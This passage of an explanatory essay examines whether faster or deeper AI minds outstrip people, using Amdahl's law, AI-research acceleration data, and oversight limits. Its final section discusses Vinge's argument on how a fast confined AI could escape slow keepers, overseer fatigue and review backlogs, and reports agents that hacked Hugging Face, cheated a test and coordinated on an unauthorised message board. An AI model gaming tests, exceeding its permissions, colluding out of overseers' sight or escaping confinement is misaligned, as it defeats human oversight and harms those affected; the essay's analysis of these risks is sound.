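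In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a more general form of this objection. Computability theory is the study of which problems a computer could ever solve, while complexity theory is the study of how the time and memory needed grow as a problem gets larger. Aaronson argues that some differences in amount are so vast that we should treat them as differences in kind. One of his examples is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

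Aaronson also shows that if machines are unable to converse like people, computability theory can't explain why. A table listing every possible conversation of up to $10^{20}$ bits, with a suitable reply next to each, would be finite. A computer could therefore in principle hold a human conversation by looking up its replies, although the table would not fit in the observable universe. The same reasoning applies to Deutsch's argument. The fact that people can compute anything in principle doesn't mean they can grasp every thought.

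A packing problem shows how quickly costs can grow. Someone wants to know whether any selection from a pile of objects weighs exactly 100 kilograms. The simplest method tries every selection, and each added object doubles the number of selections because it can be in or out. A computer that tries a billion selections a second would need these times:

| Objects | Time needed | Time needed at a million times the speed |
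|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second | 1 microsecond |
| 60 | 37 years | 19 minutes |
| 80 | 38 million years | 38 years |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 40 million years |

When each added object doubles the computing time, a computer that runs a million times faster can handle only about 20 more objects in the same time, because 20 doublings make about a million. If the computing time grew as the square of the number of objects instead, the same increase in speed would let it handle 1,000 times as many.

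Aaronson's own example comes from a letter the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols. A computer can answer by trying all $2^n$ binary strings, but for $n = 1{,}000$ there are about $10^{301}$ of them. Even if each check took a single operation, a kilogram of matter computing at Lloyd's physical limit would need about $10^{243}$ years.

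Even if two minds differ "only" in speed and memory, the gap between them can therefore be too large for anything in the universe to close. But a deeper mind that uses the same method needs just as much time and memory. It gets further only if it has a better method, like thinking of the colours of the squares in the sawn-off chessboard problem. People can learn that method in a minute once they are shown it. We can't tell from complexity theory whether they could learn every method that a deeper mind might find.

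Complexity theory distinguishes finding a solution from checking one. If someone proposes a selection of objects from a pile, anyone can check it by adding up the weights, but no known method always finds a correct selection quickly when the pile is large. Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient method for finding them, though nobody has proved it. If they are wrong, he says, it would be as if everyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

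### Whether intelligence has an upper limit

Hutter takes seriously the possibility that people are already close to the highest possible intelligence, in which case no machine could be far above them. In tic-tac-toe, any careful adult plays as well as possible. Chess also has a best strategy, which is to search every line to the end of the game and choose moves assuming the opponent will do the same. Hutter thinks there might just be enough matter in the universe to build a machine that could do this, so in practice players can get closer to the limit without reaching it.

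He measures intelligence in general by how well an agent achieves its goals, averaged over all the environments it might face, with more weight on simpler ones. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, so real machines could only approach it.

A bounded score can still conceal an unlimited increase on another scale. If $I$ is a chess program's score, where 1 is perfect play, we could measure its intelligence by

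$$\frac{1}{1 - I}$$

Programs that score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 on the original scale then score 10, 100 and 1,000 on the new one, which goes to infinity as $I$ approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.999 is only slightly better than one at 0.99. He adds that among highly intelligent rivals a tiny advantage might still decide who survives, much as a split second can decide a race.

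How much a limit matters depends on how far below it people are. Kelly asks what evidence there is that people aren't already at the limit. Hutter doubts that they are, although he can't rule it out, and he knows of no good argument that people are near the limit even for biological minds. Chess supports his doubt, since programs now play far better than any human champion, so the best human play was well below the limit. But people may be closer to the limit in other kinds of thinking.

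### Whether there is one scale

Kelly also denies that intelligence has a single scale on which a machine could be "above" people. Squirrels can remember where they put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different things. Aircraft don't fly the way birds do, and Kelly expects machines to think in new ways too. If a machine solved a problem that people couldn't, he would call it different from people rather than smarter.

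Kelly is right that a single ranking of minds may not exist, but depth doesn't need one, because whether a mind can solve a given problem doesn't depend on how it ranks overall. A machine might also exceed people in every kind of thinking they care about. Kelly thinks trade-offs make this impossible, because a general-purpose mind can't do everything as well as specialised ones. But the machine would only have to do each thing better than people do, even if some specialised machine did it better still.

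### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach (what it can do as it is) from its indirect reach (what it can do by first building or improving minds). This distinction resolves part of the disagreement. Deutsch's steps 3 and 4 depend on indirect reach, because they let people add whatever speed, memory or special hardware they lack. Hutter's comparison with dogs concerns direct reach. Both can be right if people can't solve a problem as they are but can eventually build whatever they need to solve it.

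Dogs have almost no indirect reach because they can't design minds. This may be the important boundary between dogs and people, and people may be on the favourable side even if other minds understand far more. But indirect reach doesn't guarantee understanding. Someone who builds a machine that proves a theorem will know the theorem is true but may not be able to follow the proof.

### Whether people could follow an explanation

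If Deutsch is right, people could follow any explanation a machine could give, as long as they had enough time, enough motivation and suitable tools. If they got stuck, it would be because they lacked background knowledge, and more teaching would help. Good players have learned from game programs that beat them, which fits this prediction, but they may have learned only what was easiest to pass on.

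If Vinge and Bostrom are right, teaching would help people only up to a point. A machine could give them a simpler account, much as a person can train a dog to push a door open without explaining hinges. The dog can use the door but would not know what to do if a hinge broke. Likewise, people might be able to use a machine's answer without knowing when it would fail.

Aaronson's distinction between finding and checking suggests that people could often confirm an answer without following the thinking behind it. They could check a proposed selection from 100 objects in a few minutes and still have no idea how the machine found it. They could also check a proof line by line, unless it was too long, but they might still not understand why the theorem was true. Many useful answers, such as advice on how to run a country, have no such quick check.

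Hutter's prediction depends on how close people are to the upper limit of intelligence. If they are near it, they could record what fast machines do, replay it in slow motion and understand it. If they are far below it, he expects a society of machines to look increasingly like noise from outside, partly because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. The point about compression applies to messages that machines write for one another. He accepts that machines could also slow down and send information as fast as people can absorb it, but he expects intelligent exchange between the two to become impossible after a while.

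On Kelly's view, the answer depends on the kind of mind doing the thinking. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, in the version on his website, The Technium, lists 26 possible kinds. The first is a human mind that answers faster, and people could presumably follow its reasoning if they had time. The last uses quantum computing and has a logic that people can't understand.

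## What speed gains when the rest of the world stays slow

Faster thinking shortens a project only by reducing the time spent thinking. A mind with a speed factor of 1,000 that runs a day-long laboratory test waits about 2.7 years of its own time for the result. It can plan its next hundred experiments while it waits, but it can't get the result any sooner.

### A fast mind in a slow environment

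As Hutter points out, nothing changes between an agent and its environment if both speed up equally. The results differ when only one does.

If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each decision but has less time to process it. Hutter compares the benefit to getting more done when very slow colleagues start answering faster. Beyond some point, though, the agent can't process the extra information or even search through it.

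If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but observes less per hour of its own time. Its decisions are better reasoned but less informed when measured by its own clock. They are better overall when measured by the environment's clock, because the agent receives as much information per day as before and thinks about it more. Hutter suspects there is also a limit to what an agent can do with a fixed amount of information, though he finds this less clear.

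For a coin, that limit is easy to find. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 60% of the time, and someone flips it once a day. After ten days it has landed heads six times. The odds that it is the biased coin are now

$$\frac{0.6^6 \times 0.4^4}{0.5^{10}} \approx 1.2$$

to one. A person can work this out in a few minutes. A mind a million times faster gets the same answer in under a millisecond, then has to wait until tomorrow for the next flip.

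### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the most that anyone can gain by accelerating part of a job. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967, about computers with many processors. If a share $f$ of the work runs $s$ times faster and the rest keeps its old pace, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for a laboratory. If the thinking runs 100 times faster, it takes 0.9 weeks and the project takes 10.9 weeks, which is about 9 times faster. Even instant thinking would leave the 10 weeks of waiting, so faster thinking alone can't make the project more than 10 times faster.

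| Share of the work accelerated | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Once the project takes 10.9 weeks, even faster thinking can save less than one more week, whereas doubling the laboratory's speed would save five. The law assumes that the steps stay the same and happen one after another. Much of the disagreement about fast AI is over how much a machine could change those steps.

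### What fills the slow share

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Even such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would face delays, and Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists five limits on what more intelligence can achieve:

- **The pace of the outside world.** Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months and human trials years. Many experiments also have to follow one another, because each builds on the last.
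- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few collider results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors in measurement grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days.
- **People.** Laws on clinical trials, the habits of the public and the behaviour of governments all slow things down. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect such constraints.
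- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit has a minimum energy cost.

Manufacturing and AI research have slow steps of their own. A factory needs time to make a new chip, and training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. People also have to review much of what machines produce.

Kelly is more sceptical in The Technium's *Thinkism*, his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He expects "not much" to happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary experiments haven't happened yet. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

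The collider example is plausible, but old data sometimes contain discoveries that nobody has made. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. They took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. More thinking might have shortened that delay considerably. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery. He objects mainly to the idea that discovery would be instant, which Amodei also rejects.

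The record of science as a whole gives Kelly some support. According to AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?*, the number of papers published per year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed by every available measure. The essay compares producing papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. But progress is much harder to measure than the number of papers, and later discoveries may be harder to make.

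### Ways around the slow share

Simulation can replace some experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which used to take laboratories months or years to determine, and Amodei cites it as a proof of principle. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had already worked out. Kelly is right that someone still has to test a model against reality, at the pace of the real thing, but a good model can reduce the amount of testing. If it rules out 990 of 1,000 candidate drugs, the laboratory has ten left to try.

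Better experimental design can save even more time. Suppose one of 1,024 genes causes a disease in mice, and switching it off cures them. Each test takes a week, so testing one gene at a time would take about ten years on average. If a test can switch off many genes at once, each test can rule out half the remaining genes, and ten tests are enough. The laboratory can also run all ten in the same week. It gives each gene a ten-digit binary number, and each test switches off every gene with a 1 in a particular position. The pattern of cures gives the number of the gene that causes the disease. The saving comes entirely from the design, since each test still takes a week, though a real search would be more complicated because genes interact.

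Running many projects at once helps if they don't depend on one another, and Amodei thinks most major discoveries in biology don't. He guesses that AI could make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical of 100 years' worth in a single year. The average rates are similar, so the difference must come from delays. If every discovery needs five rounds of four-month experiments, none will be complete in the first 20 months, however many laboratories work on them, but hundreds could arrive together after that.

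Some of the delays that people cause may also be avoidable. Robots could run experiments overnight, and Amodei suggests that AI could help improve the clinical trial system or create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. But some of the delay in trials protects patients. If a side effect takes a year to appear, thinking harder about the first month's data may not reveal it.

Amodei expects intelligence to get around more of these obstacles over time, for instance by inventing cell-culture tests that replace animal tests. In terms of Amdahl's law, the slow share would shrink but not disappear.

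### The slow corporations

AI research is an important case because its results can speed up the next round of research. The main obstacle there is computation for experiments, since a company whose researchers suddenly think 50 times faster still has the same chips. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the problem by imagining three companies, measuring their computation in H100s, the Nvidia chip:

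| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to today's leading companies | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

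AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers running at 50 times human speed. In one calendar year, they have 50 years to think but only one year's computation. NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future, with human staff.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, or larger, so he expects it to multiply progress at least tenfold. His best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why extra labour stops helping at just the level humans happen to provide. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than us could make the same comparison, with our NormalCorp as their AutomatedCorp.

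SlowCorp could do badly even if AutomatedCorp gained little. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows much less wheat, but one with a hundred times the usual water grows hardly any more. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is so finely balanced, because the computation it uses grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years and remained useful. SlowCorp might also do badly because companies have organised their work around the present ratio of people to chips, a handicap that would not show how much AutomatedCorp gains.

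A commenter on *Slow corporations* raised the more specific objection that progress may depend on how many experiments researchers can run at nearly the size of the largest models. Fast researchers can't run more of those without more chips. The commenter doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on something as small as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Someone suggested in reply that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller top model. It would use perhaps 1,000 times less training computation, giving up about four years of progress, but could then run many experiments near that size.

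The thought experiment helps expose inconsistent intuitions, but its numbers are guesses. If the companies differed only in speed, thinking would have to make up about 97% of the work for a 50-fold speedup to produce a 20-fold gain. AutomatedCorp also has more and better researchers, so the required share could be lower. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research based on interviews with AI researchers that puts the possible acceleration between 2 and 20 times.

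### Code and released software

Software is a good place to look for Amdahl's law in practice, because developers leave records of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The combined effects of the tools were:

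| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge changes | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%. If coding is about 40% of the work and became 2.4 times as fast while everything else kept its old pace, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.3 times.

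Demirer and colleagues use a different model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work. In a simple version with equal weights, where $X$ is the code, $H$ the human effort and both start at 1, the output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

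If $X$ grows without limit while $H$ stays at 1, $Y$ rises only to about 1.26, so unlimited code would increase that stage's output by about 26%.

The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them. The researchers could measure quality only indirectly, and they left out software that companies write for their own use.

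### Whether AI has sped up AI research

Controlled experiments on how much AI tools speed up developers have become difficult to run. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers were 19% less productive with AI tools. METR (2026) reported in February that a newer experiment gave an unreliable answer, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who refused probably included many of the people AI helps most. METR thought the tools probably sped developers up more than they had a year earlier.

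OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The company cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. The figures also don't show how much faster the research as a whole is going.

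The best evidence on that comes from METR, which spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of test results had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that new staff, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

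Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where they estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, if AI made half of the company's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times faster.

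METR's estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) gives its wider range as 1.3 to 3 times and lists several caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts partly by arguing that the details would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026).

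The result still surprised some well-informed people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This forecast was for current tools, not the fully automated researchers of AutomatedCorp, but it suggests he was not inclined to overestimate the effect. Zvi also notes that the case for acceleration is much weaker when based only on the models Anthropic has released.

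On present evidence, AI has probably sped up progress at one leading company by somewhat less than a factor of two. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in this conclusion.

### Whether depth helps more than speed

In Amdahl's law, a faster mind reduces only the term $f/s$. A deeper mind may also reduce $1 - f$, the slow share, by finding a plan with fewer slow steps. Numbering the genes in binary did this, and a better drug can too. Amodei attributes much of the length of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, because researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many.

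A fast mind could use its waiting time to come up with many plans, but trying them until one works is practical only if each test is quick. Suppose each test takes a month in a laboratory and the tests run one at a time. A mind whose ideas each have a 1% chance of working needs 300 tests, or 25 years, for a 95% chance of success. A mind whose ideas work 30% of the time needs nine tests, or nine months. Slower testing therefore makes good judgement more valuable and extra speed less so.

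AI research may already show this pattern. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers who handled the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas, which AI models helped carry out. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of these researchers credited OpenAI's coding agent with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Others said the agents still lacked "research taste", roughly the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. These accounts rely on memory, and people may undervalue a machine's part in their ideas. The accounts suggest that most of the gain so far has come from carrying out human ideas faster, and that better ideas from the machines could add to it.

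Some limits affect deep and fast minds equally. Ten coin flips contain the same information for both, and neither can forecast a chaotic system much further ahead than the available measurements allow. Depth can even lengthen the slow part of a project. A regulator who can assess an ordinary proposal in a week may need a year for one that depends on ideas no person has had before.

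## Overseeing systems that act faster than people can review

To oversee an AI system, people must be able to watch, understand, correct and stop what it does. A fast system can prevent this, even when each of its actions would be easy to understand, because the overseer may react too late or the system may produce more than the overseer can read.

Suppose an agent that takes 10 actions a second starts making a mistake. If the person in charge needs five minutes to notice and decide what to do, the agent takes

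$$10 \times 300 = 3{,}000$$

actions before anyone stops it. Another agent takes only 600 actions an hour, but its reviewer can check only 60. After ten hours the reviewer has checked 600 of 6,000 actions, and 5,400 are waiting.

Adding reviewers reduces the backlog but doesn't make the reaction any faster. Ten reviewers could keep up with the slower agent, but ten people who each need five minutes to react are no quicker than one. A backlog can also delay review. A single reviewer who checks the actions in order, without a break, reaches the 6,000th after 100 hours, 90 hours after the agent took it.

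### Keepers who think a million times more slowly

The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement could not work in practice. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with limited access to outside data, by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He had little doubt that the captives would find a way to escape over some years, as they experienced time.

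At that speed factor, ten years pass for the prisoner in just over five minutes of the keepers' time. The argument is much weaker at lower speeds. At a factor of 26, which is Gemini 3.5 Flash's speed by one of the human yardsticks, ten years of thought would take more than four months of the keepers' time.

The comparison also assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. A person locked in a house almost certainly does, but speed doesn't make a machine want to escape. A machine might still try because something outside would help it finish a task, so the people overseeing it can't safely assume that it has no motive.

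Thinking time also can't replace information. A prisoner who doesn't know how the lock works can think of a million possible designs without learning which one is on the door. A language model starts with more to go on, because its training text probably describes many kinds of locks and guards, but it would still have to find out which ones it faces.

How much the prisoner can find out depends on how quickly it gets replies. If it can only exchange messages with its keepers, and they take a minute over each reply, a hundred replies take 190 years of its time. It has plenty of time to choose its words but sees how the keepers respond only a hundred times. If it can reach other computers that respond in a millisecond, it can try 300,000 things one after another in five minutes of the keepers' time.

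Vinge also assumes that the prisoner keeps thinking while the keepers decide. If they can pause it after each message, they can take a year to read what it wrote and no time passes for the prisoner. But pausing loses much of the benefit of a fast machine, and the keepers may still misunderstand what they read. His argument is therefore stronger for a machine that runs continuously and can act on other computers, as many agents now do, than for one that stops after every answer.

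### The crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets had to deal with machines that outpaced their overseers well before there were AI agents. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated the crash. Their findings appeared in the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, and a blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces most of the summary. The events centred on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies:

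| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3% as high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, also sell |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders pass over 27,000 contracts among themselves but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
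| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic system pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and then recovers |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The fund had set its program to aim for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When the high-frequency traders bought and resold the same contracts, volume rose and the program sold faster. It finished the sale in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the fund more than five hours, partly because people placed some of the orders by hand.

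No person could have worked out what was happening in the last 15 seconds of the fall. But the program had been selling for 13 minutes by then, and it kept selling until about 2:51. Someone at the fund could have stopped it, so the speed of trading doesn't fully explain the crash. The fund had also chosen a program that sold regardless of price, on a day when traders were already nervous.

The trouble then moved to individual shares. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically after a large price move, so that people could assess the situation before resuming. They had to consider whether their data were wrong, how much they might lose, and whether there had been some disaster they had not heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Others traded by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only some of the shares.

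Each firm protected itself by pausing, but together the pauses left too few buyers. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. They could reverse these trades because they had records of every trade and rules for cancelling obvious errors.

Within weeks of the crash, the exchanges proposed longer pauses. The SEC described their plan, which would stop trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by more than 10% in the preceding five. Separate rules halt the whole market after a very large fall, as happened four times in March 2020. The exchanges reviewed those halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

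The five-second pause seems to have worked even though nobody had time to think during it. It gave buyers' orders a chance to arrive while the selling eased. CME Group, which runs the exchange, credited the pause with helping the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but the regulators' timings also show that the price stopped falling then. A halt in one market doesn't stop trading in the markets connected to it, and CME Group pointed out that share prices kept falling steeply without such a pause.

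### Price swings faster than human reaction

Some price swings are over before a person could notice them. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched price records from 2006 to 2011 for swings of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, in which the price moved at least ten times in one direction before turning. They found 18,520, about 12 per trading day if the records cover all six years. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice something and act.

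Swings lasting longer than a second followed a power law, a common pattern in markets in which doubling the size of a swing makes it rarer by a constant factor. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included falls shorter than about 650 milliseconds and rises shorter than about 950. They took these durations as the boundary between a market of people and machines and a market of machines alone.

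They explained the change with a model of crowding. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple, so many programs must share a few strategies, and those with the same strategy buy or sell together. With $N$ traders, the typical size of price fluctuations grows in proportion to $N$ if they crowd into a few strategies, but only to $\sqrt{N}$ if their strategies vary. A hundred times as many traders would make fluctuations a hundred times larger in the crowded market and ten times larger in the varied one.

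A later study, *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018) by Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, cast doubt on part of this explanation. It found that a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of such swings. One oversized order can move a price without programs reacting to one another, and a person may have placed it. So there is much better evidence that people can't intervene in these swings than that interacting machines cause them.

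Traders have mostly accepted the problem. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, US shares still had about a dozen such swings a day when it was written, and many traders had stopped tracking them because they were so common. Each swing directly affects only one share. People can tolerate a system they can't stop in time if each failure is small and doesn't spread. An agent that can delete a company's records in half a second would need other safeguards.

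### More code than reviewers can read

Software companies now provide the best evidence on review backlogs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before merging. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025.

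| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, total | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company kept up mainly by letting changes skip human review. If the share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

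The quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as roughly flat. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. Over the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because a lot of obviously broken code would probably have forced developers to undo many more changes.

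A stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality, though, because the company had changed who decided what to merge. If reviewers become more lenient as the code gets worse, the merge rate can stay the same. A revert also requires someone to notice a problem and trace it to a particular change, and people may notice less when they read less of the code. Neither the merge rate nor the revert rate counts security holes that nobody has found, or code that works now but will be hard to change next year.

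The number of problems can also grow even when the rates do not. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, but total pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold, so reverts fell as a share of pull requests.

The data come from one company that was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on what developers spent on it. He and his colleagues also can't say exactly how much of the higher output AI caused. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46, which is less than the raw doubling because other things changed at the company during the same months. The uncertainty matters little for the backlog, since reviewers had to deal with every change regardless of what produced it.

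Academic publishing has a similar problem. Kostakos (2026) observes in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects AI systems to both write and review papers eventually, and proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the prose, since good prose no longer indicates good work.

### A message board with 70,000 entries

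In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a six-day investigation of the incident, conducted for METR at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

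The incident lasted from 7 to 13 July, so the agents posted about 10,000 items a day, or seven a minute. Someone reading one item a minute for eight hours a day would need about 146 working days to read them all. Keeping up would take 21 such readers, assuming they knew the board existed and could understand each item on its own.

The agents also moved quickly at the start. Greenblatt (2026) reports that they found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, which a daily check could have missed until the next morning. But the hack itself took several days, so people would have had time to stop it if they had understood what was happening. The amount of material to review was probably a bigger obstacle than the overseers' reaction time.

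### How overseeing wears people down

So far we have assumed that the reviewer checks 60 actions an hour with the same care all day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that real reviewers get worse, partly because of the work itself.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. The operator still has to step in when the machine fails, usually in a rare and difficult case. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many permission requests from AI agents stop paying attention to what they approve.

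If one request in 1,000 should be refused, a reviewer who handles 60 an hour will see one about every 17 hours of work. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time and will finish faster than a careful colleague.

Approvals from tired overseers may also affect later systems, because developers often train models on people's reactions. If overseers readily accept confident summaries that are easy to skim, training can favour such summaries, which makes careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and it could happen without any developer intending it.

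Research on automation has long found that people accept wrong suggestions from machines and lose track of processes they only watch. The evidence on agents is newer and weaker, consisting largely of developers' accounts of their own experience. Years of supervising agents could plausibly erode expert skill, but nobody has had time to observe it. The reviewers in He and colleagues' company approved more changes without comment, as approval fatigue would predict, but they may also have been saving their comments for the changes that needed them.

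People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but there is good reason to expect this to be harder. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent carries out a long plan while the person tries to follow it.

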